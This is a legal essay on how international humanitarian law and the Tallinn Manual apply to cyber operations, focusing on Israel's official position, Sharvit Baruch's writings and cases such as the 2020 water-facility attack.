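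Precaution also affects the choice of weapon. Diamond thought a party could "conceivably" have to use a cyber operation instead of a more destructive bomb. Schmitt says more firmly that the law requires the cyber option if the attacker has it, can feasibly use it, and gives up no military advantage by doing so. For example, an army could use a cyber operation to lock a drawbridge in the raised position, so that enemy troops cannot cross but civilians can use the bridge again later. The condition about military advantage leaves commanders considerable discretion. Using a cyber capability may reveal the weakness it exploits, so a commander could argue that it is worth saving for a more important target.

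### Disabling a shared data centre

Suppose two states are at war and one plans to use code to disable a data centre in the other. The centre carries messages between military headquarters and holds the patient records of several hospitals. The code would stop the servers for three days without breaking equipment or deleting data.

If only injury and physical damage count, the planners must first ask whether anyone is likely to get hurt. If the hospitals have paper copies and will suffer only delays, the operation is not an attack. The planners must still take constant care to spare civilians, but the proportionality rule does not require them to weigh these delays against the military gain, even if that gain is tiny.

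If the planners expect patients to die because doctors cannot see which drugs are safe for them, the operation is an attack even on this narrow reading. Several governments, including Denmark and the United States, count such indirect harm. The planners would then have to weigh the likely deaths and injuries, but not the loss of the records service itself.

If loss of function counts too, the operation is an attack from the start. The military traffic probably makes the centre a lawful target, but the planners must treat three days without records as civilian damage and look for a less harmful method, such as blocking only the military traffic. They might justify the operation if it cut off headquarters' communications during a decisive battle, but it would be much harder to justify if it only delayed routine supply orders.

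The wider definition does not guarantee this result. Kolb and Germanier note that several states, including the United States and Britain, regard an object with both military and civilian parts as wholly military. On that view, a commander weighs the harm outside the target but not the loss of the target's own civilian use. Kolb and Germanier reject this for cyber operations, because code rarely damages neighbouring buildings and usually does harm by ending a service. They knew of only two cyberattacks, both on steel plants, that might have caused physical side effects like those of a bomb. Their argument is convincing here, because the hospitals' loss is the main harm to civilians.

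Deleting the records would also raise the question of whether data is an "object". Biggio and Kastelic found 11 states that had addressed this. Seven said data is an object, two said it is not, and two wanted further study. Hospitals have some protection in either case, since parties to a conflict must respect and protect medical units. The Red Cross is also developing a digital emblem to mark medical systems the way its physical emblem marks ambulances. As Liivoja notes, only medical services that already qualify for special protection under IHL could use it, so it would not cover all health data.

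### Sharvit Baruch on conventional war

Sharvit Baruch has explained distinction and proportionality mainly in relation to Israel's wars with Hamas and Hezbollah. In the Hebrew article *החזית המשפטית הבינלאומית של המערכה הצבאית* (The International Legal Front of the Military Campaign), Sharvit Baruch (2022) argued that armies can comply with the laws of war because the rules grew out of military practice. A school or hospital loses its immunity if the enemy launches attacks or stores weapons there. Proportionality is judged by what a reasonable military commander would have decided with the information available at the time, not by how many people died. The commander must count civilians who are likely to stay behind after a warning. She had previously argued that Israel must respect the law even if its enemies do not, and she now added the legal reason that IHL does not depend on reciprocity.

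Eleven days after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, she and her INSS colleague Tammy Caner applied these principles to Gaza in *The Legal Aspects of Hamas's Murderous Attack on Israel*. They wrote that removing the threat from Hamas would bring a military advantage so great that strikes could be proportionate even if they harmed a considerable number of civilians. They added that "one can also argue", as the United States does, that buildings in military use have lost their civilian nature, so damage to them does not count in the proportionality assessment. They did not clearly adopt this argument.

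In June 2025, Sharvit Baruch and Caner put more weight on the limits in *Operation "Gideon's Chariots" – Crossing Red Lines?*, which concerned a plan to move much of Gaza's population into designated zones. A temporary evacuation that protects civilians from fighting is lawful, but Israeli politicians had linked the plan to "voluntary emigration". Sharvit Baruch and Caner wrote that forcibly displacing civilians to drive them out of Gaza would cross a red line, as would depriving them of what they need to live. If the government ordered severe crimes, commanders would have a duty to disobey. Wherever Israel gained effective control, it would also have to provide food, water, medicine and even electricity.

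None of these principles depends on the type of weapon, so most of them should carry over to cyber operations, though this is an inference and she has not said so. An army could not use code to shut down a town's water supply in order to drive out the residents, just as it could not bomb the pumps for that purpose. It would still be bound by IHL even if the enemy had hacked its hospitals. Her account of how civilian buildings lose their immunity suggests that the data centre would be a lawful target. If the forfeiture argument also applied to servers, damage to the centre itself would not count in the assessment, but harm to the patients still would, because the argument covers only objects.

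The standard of the reasonable commander is harder to apply to cyber operations, because few officers can predict what will fail when a server stops, while an experienced officer has some idea of what a bomb will do to a street. Sharvit Baruch wrote that the law allows for the uncertainty of combat, but she did not say how little a commander may know about a network and still act reasonably. Diamond would have the commander call off the attack if the necessary expertise is missing.

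Her articles also leave open whether loss of function counts as damage, whether data counts as an object, and whether a commander who could use code must use it instead of a bomb. In 2022 she objected to attempts to restrict armies by reading new limits into the law. This is only weak evidence that she would reject a wide definition of attack, because she was not writing about cyber operations, and governments whose own armies it would restrict, including those of France and Germany, now support the wide definition.

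## Israel's legal position and the Tallinn Manual

Israel does not accept the wide definition of attack that France and Germany support. Its deputy attorney general for international law, Schöndorf, explained why in a speech at the US Naval War College on 8 December 2020. In *Israel’s perspective on Key Legal and Practical Issues*, Schöndorf (2020) acknowledged that the government had until then largely avoided saying how particular rules apply in cyberspace. His conclusions are often close to those of the Tallinn Manual. The main differences concern operations that disable a system without breaking it, a state's duty to stop hackers on its territory, and how lawyers should identify rules for cyberspace.

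### Force and self-defence

Schöndorf accepted that the UN Charter's ban on force covers cyber operations. In his view, a cyber operation can be a use of force if it can be expected to cause death, injury or physical damage that would count as force if a conventional weapon caused it. His example was an intruder who reprograms another state's railway controls so that trains are likely to collide. Since the test depends on the expected result, the operation could presumably count even if a signaller stopped the trains in time.

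The Manual's second edition compares an operation's scale and effects with those of conventional uses of force, and the railway example would also count as a use of force under that test. The experts were more open than Schöndorf to including operations that cause no physical damage, which they would judge by factors such as severity and directness. Schöndorf said only that lawyers might examine such operations further as practice develops. Under his current test, the 2007 attacks on Estonia's banks and government networks would probably not be a use of force.

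He also said that a state may defend itself against an actual or imminent armed attack by a non-state actor, provided its response is necessary and proportionate. The state may respond by cyber or kinetic means, regardless of which the attacker used. Most of the Manual's experts also accepted self-defence against a group acting without state backing, though a minority did not. Israel agrees with Germany and Denmark on this point and disagrees with France and Brazil.

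### Attacks and data in wartime

Under IHL, Schöndorf counted an operation as an attack only if one would expect it to kill or injure people or to cause more than minimal physical damage. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that defines attacks, but he considered his reading consistent with both the Protocol and custom. He argued that armies have long used some kinds of electronic warfare, propaganda, economic sanctions and the seizure of property, and that lawyers have never treated these as attacks. He concluded that loss of function alone does not make an operation an attack, and that no special rule for cyberspace had emerged to change this.

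The history is good evidence about radio jamming, whose effects end when the jammer is switched off, but weaker evidence about code that keeps a power station idle for weeks, because older wars offer few parallels. Diamond relied on some of the same practices, but only to exclude minor interference, and he still thought disabling vital infrastructure could be an attack.

Israel does count a loss of function that causes or results from physical damage. Cutting the electricity at a military airfield, for example, may be an attack if an aircraft is likely to crash as a result. Schöndorf added that damage is a factual question and does not depend on how the other side deals with the fault. This seems to exclude the test that most of the Manual's experts favoured, which counts a loss of function if engineers have to replace physical parts. His objection has some merit because an attacker can't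 easily predict how the enemy will make repairs, but a machine that can't run without new parts is hard to distinguish from a physically damaged one.

Israel's position on data is mostly the same as the Tallinn Manual's. Schöndorf said that only tangible things are objects under IHL, and most of the Manual's experts reached the same conclusion about the law as it stood. Deleting data can still be part of an attack if it is likely to cause physical harm.

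On this reading, disabling the shared data centre is not an attack if the planners expect only delays at the hospitals. If they expect patients to die, it may be an attack, but Schöndorf required some likelihood of the harm and an adequate causal link to the operation. The airfield example suggests that a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug would not break this link, because a pilot's decisions also come between the power cut and the crash, although a lawyer for the planners might argue otherwise. Permanently deleting the patient records would change little, since only the expected harm to patients would count, not the loss of the records.

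The planners could not ignore the hospitals altogether. Schöndorf said that armies cannot "blatantly disregard" harm to civilians in any military operation, and that the duty to respect and protect medical units applies whether or not an operation is an attack. That second duty could matter a great deal here, because if the centre held pension records instead, civilians would have to rely on the ban on blatant disregard, which gives a commander little idea of how much harm is too much.

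### Due diligence, countermeasures and evidence

Under the Manual's second edition, the duty of due diligence requires a state to take all feasible measures to end cyber operations from its territory that affect another state's rights and do it serious harm. Schöndorf regarded this as a voluntary norm, as a UN group of government experts had listed it in 2015. He argued that the duty developed mainly in environmental law, where a government can regulate a polluting power plant, whereas private companies run most of cyberspace. National computer emergency teams warn and help one another, but he saw no evidence that states consider this a legal obligation. *Israel’s approach on the Application of International Law to Cyberspace*, a later, undated summary from Israel's mission in Geneva, adds that cutting off a provider's traffic could harm freedom of expression.

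Because Israel denies that a due diligence rule exists, it cannot easily accuse a foreign government of breaking one. If a government knowingly left a criminal group's servers running while the group attacked Israeli companies, Israel would need another legal basis for countermeasures against that government.

Schöndorf also argued that a state has no absolute duty to announce a cyber countermeasure in advance, because the warned government could block it. The Manual's experts generally expected notice but allowed urgent countermeasures without it, so he and they differ mainly on how often the exception applies.

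Schöndorf called attribution a technical matter and said that concern about mistakes was becoming "more of a theoretical issue", since states have become better at it and can use information from allies and companies. A state may decide whether to publish its evidence. The Manual's experts also found no duty to publish, though they thought publishing could be prudent. Schöndorf's confidence is hard to reconcile with the months that investigators needed to trace the SolarWinds intrusion. Secrecy also prevents other governments from checking an accusation that may be the victim's reason for using force.

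Israel has moved a little closer to the Manual on sovereignty. The Manual's second edition includes a binding rule against cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. In 2020 Schöndorf took no definitive position on whether sovereignty is such a rule. In the later summary, Israel's mission in Geneva calls respect for territorial sovereignty a "firmly-entrenched legal rule", but says its application to cyberspace is uncertain because states often access computers abroad without anyone treating this as a violation. The summary also repeats the requirement of physical harm for attacks, a view Biggio and Kastelic still attributed to Israel in 2026.

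### The 2020 attack on Israel's water facilities

In April 2020 a cyberattack hit Israeli water facilities. Israeli officials alleged that Iran was behind it and had aimed to tamper with chlorine levels, according to *Israel, Cyberattacks and International Law* (Mimran and Shany, 2020). Israel reportedly responded with a cyberattack on Iranian port facilities.

Under Schöndorf's test, the water attack was a use of force if it was likely to make people ill, as a saboteur might by pouring chemicals into a reservoir, even though the plan failed. The test would not be met if the intruders could change the chlorine level only slightly, or if safety equipment was certain to stop the contaminated water. The answer depends on what the intruders could do to the water, so the alleged motive does not settle it.

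It is harder to say whether it was also an armed attack, since Schöndorf did not explain how grave a use of force must be to justify self-defence. An operation likely to poison a whole town would be a strong candidate. Even then, once the intrusion was over, Israel could use force only to prevent further attacks, not to punish Iran.

If the operation against the ports only disrupted computers, it was not a use of force under Israel's test. Israel could then defend it as a countermeasure and would not necessarily have had to announce it. Israel would have to show that Iran was responsible for an unlawful act and that the operation was meant to make Iran stop. If the operation was likely to wreck cranes or make ships collide, Israel would need to rely on self-defence. A narrow definition of force therefore makes it harder for Israel to complain about attacks on its own networks, but easier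 to justify responding to them.

Several attacks on Israeli companies in late 2020 fall clearly below the threshold. In one, hackers stole client data from the insurer Shirbit and announced they were selling it after the company refused to pay a ransom. Mimran and Shany thought the timing of the speech, a week after Shirbit acknowledged the attack, could mean that Israel no longer thought better defences and quiet retaliation were enough. International law gave Israel a basis for public accusations and joint sanctions.

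### Analogy or practice

Schöndorf argued that lawyers may not presume that a customary rule from land, sea or air also applies in cyberspace. They must ask whether the practice behind the rule is closely related to the cyber activity in question, and whether states believed the rule was binding in general or only in its original setting. The law of naval blockade fails both tests. Neutrality also raises doubts because its rules already differ between settings. A state at war may not move troops across neutral land, but its warships may pass through neutral territorial waters, and each neutral state decides whether aircraft may cross its airspace. It is unclear which of these a message crossing a neutral country's cables most resembles. On Israel's view, the limits that neutrality places on operations against foreign networks are therefore less certain.

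Schmitt, in *Israel’s cautious perspective on international law in cyberspace*, called the approach "legally cautious", though it is more cautious about some rules than others. Schöndorf applied the ban on force, the right of self-defence and the protection of medical units to cyberspace without citing any cyber practice. He also kept the old understanding of objects as tangible things. He asked for new practice mainly when others proposed further limits on states, such as due diligence or a wider definition of attack.

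The Manual's defenders have a good case for applying existing rules to cyber operations by analogy. States wrote many of those rules in general terms, and the Charter's ban on force mentions no particular weapon. Governments need advice now, and if every rule had to wait for visible cyber practice, states could delay the law indefinitely by keeping their operations secret. In *Interview with Nimrod Karin*, Karin described the Manual as "the only law we have at the moment" in practical terms, though formally it has the status of a textbook. Karin served from 2006 to 2012 in the military department that Sharvit Baruch headed until 2009, and took part in government consultations about the Manual.

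Karin also found it unclear how the experts could know the existing law they set out to state, since they had no treaties on cyber warfare to consult and could not see most of the operations. Karin's answer was to treat the manual as a set of professional standards for government lawyers, which explains its usefulness better than its authority.

A workshop at Hebrew University in December 2017 produced a third approach. Waxman and Shany (2017), in *Approaches to International Cyberlaw*, report that officials and academics from Israel and NATO countries mostly agreed that existing law applies and that new treaties are unlikely, but argued heatedly about method. Many started, as the Manual's experts largely did, from the physical act that a cyber operation most resembles. This method keeps the rules clear and consistent, and builds on law that states have already accepted. Others preferred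 to ask which rules would best serve the law's purposes, such as international stability and the protection of individual rights. Critics replied that these purposes are vague and that relying on them turns law into policy.

Waxman and Shany thought that Israel and the United States, as leading cyber powers, might gain from starting with purposes, especially if they also waited to see how events developed. But they warned that technology might advance faster than the law in the meantime. Schöndorf's speech three years later was similarly cautious, though it relied on custom rather than the argument from purpose.

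### What states have done with the Manual

In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany tested the Manual against eleven cyber operations that took place after its first edition appeared in 2013. They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept its rules, and states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. Governments treated international law as optional and often responded by other means. Efrony and Shany also thought that states might come to view the rules more favourably as the need to coordinate responses to attacks grew.

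The study is good evidence that governments seldom invoked the Manual in public. It is weaker evidence that they rejected it, because a government may keep quiet to protect its intelligence sources or its freedom to conduct similar operations later. In *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, Mačák (2019) described a "glass house dilemma", in which the states best able to attack through networks also depend on them most, and so want loose rules for their own attacks but strict rules for attacks against them. In May 2018 Britain's attorney general denied that a specific rule of sovereignty prohibits intrusions into another state's computers. That October Britain accused Russian military intelligence of flagrantly violating international law through a series of cyberattacks, but did not say which rule Russia had broken.

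Mačák also argued that an expert text can influence the law even if states reject parts of it, because their reactions become evidence of what they believe. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by private experts, is a precedent. Several military manuals drew on it, and the United States told the International Court of Justice that it thought most of the provisions reflected customary law. In *The Slow Process of Normativizing Cyberspace*, Tsagourias (2019) compared the legal order to a building with conduct on the ground floor, law above it and public values at the top, connected by stairs that run in both directions. A gap between conduct and rules may therefore mean that the law is still forming.

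States have since said much more about how international law applies to cyber operations. ComplexDiscovery reports that 17 NATO members had published national positions by early 2026, and that the European Union adopted a common declaration in November 2024. These texts give the editors of the Manual's third edition far more material. When the University of Reading announced the project, project director Schmitt pointed to the positions states were taking through their statements and practice. The third edition still appears to be unpublished in late 2026. Its experts will have to decide how to treat the points on which governments such as Israel's have openly disagreed with the second edition.

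### Afek and Sharvit Baruch

Israeli military lawyers had discussed the limits of analogy well before Schöndorf's speech. In an article published on the IDF's website in December 2014, Afek imagined a cyberattack that stops the flow of data at the New York Stock Exchange, causing investors to lose confidence and the exchange to collapse. The damage would be enormous, but the attack might not count as an armed attack under the prevailing Western test because it caused no physical damage. Afek thought the test therefore failed to reflect the outcomes the law was meant to prevent. He predicted that states would not tolerate such an attack and that international law "must be reinvented" to keep up.

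This argument from purpose supports a wider right of self-defence than Schöndorf's test does. Afek did not address one drawback, which is that if economic harm alone can justify force, Israel's enemies could invoke the same rule against Israel. The two lawyers also used the law of the sea differently. Afek mentioned with interest a comparison between cutting off access to data and blocking sea routes, whereas Schöndorf chose naval blockade as a clear example of a rule that does not carry over to cyberspace.

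Sharvit Baruch is not known to have taken a side in this dispute. She and Weinstock cited the Manual's commentary as an authority on anticipatory self-defence without discussing whether the experts who wrote it could speak for states. But they were applying its test to a conventional strike on Syria, whereas Schöndorf warned against carrying rules from conventional warfare into cyberspace. Their citation therefore does not show that she accepts the Manual's analogies for cyber operations.

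Her support for flexible rules on force partly resembles the argument from purpose, since she asked whether a rigid law would still serve its purpose. But in the same article, she and Weinstock traced changes in customary law to what states do and say, which is close to Schöndorf's emphasis on practice. Their position may conflict with his on secrecy. They wanted the United States to give a legal justification for the strike it planned on Syria in 2013, while Schöndorf defended a state's right to keep an attack, its attribution and any response secret. By their reasoning, a state that always stays silent can do little to shape new rules, although they did not apply this point to cyber operations.

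Schöndorf also left a gap on the point for which they used the Manual. He accepted self-defence against an imminent armed attack but did not define imminence. Corn, in *Israel, Cyber Sabotage and International Law*, noted that Schöndorf did not discuss Israel's views on anticipatory self-defence, a doctrine it has long embraced. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin called the strike "anticipatory self-defense at its best" and a precedent for the future. Other states condemned it almost unanimously. They reacted far more mildly when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007.

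Some lawyers conclude that states now accept earlier action against nuclear threats. Corn thought it far from clear that customary law had changed, and gave other possible reasons for the mild reaction to the strike, including Syria's efforts to hide what it had hit. The question arose again in April 2021, when a power failure, apparently caused by an explosion, disabled Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Reports attributed it to an Israeli cyber operation, which Israel did not officially confirm. If the reports were right and the operation amounted to force, Israel would probably have had to justify it as anticipatory self-defence.

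The window of opportunity test would give Israel a better argument than the *Caroline* standard. But Sharvit Baruch and Weinstock still looked for a concrete threat, so on their reasoning a nuclear programme would probably not be enough without evidence that Iran intended to attack. This inference from their discussion of Syria's chemical weapons cannot fill the gap in Israel's official position, because Sharvit Baruch had already left the military when they wrote the article.
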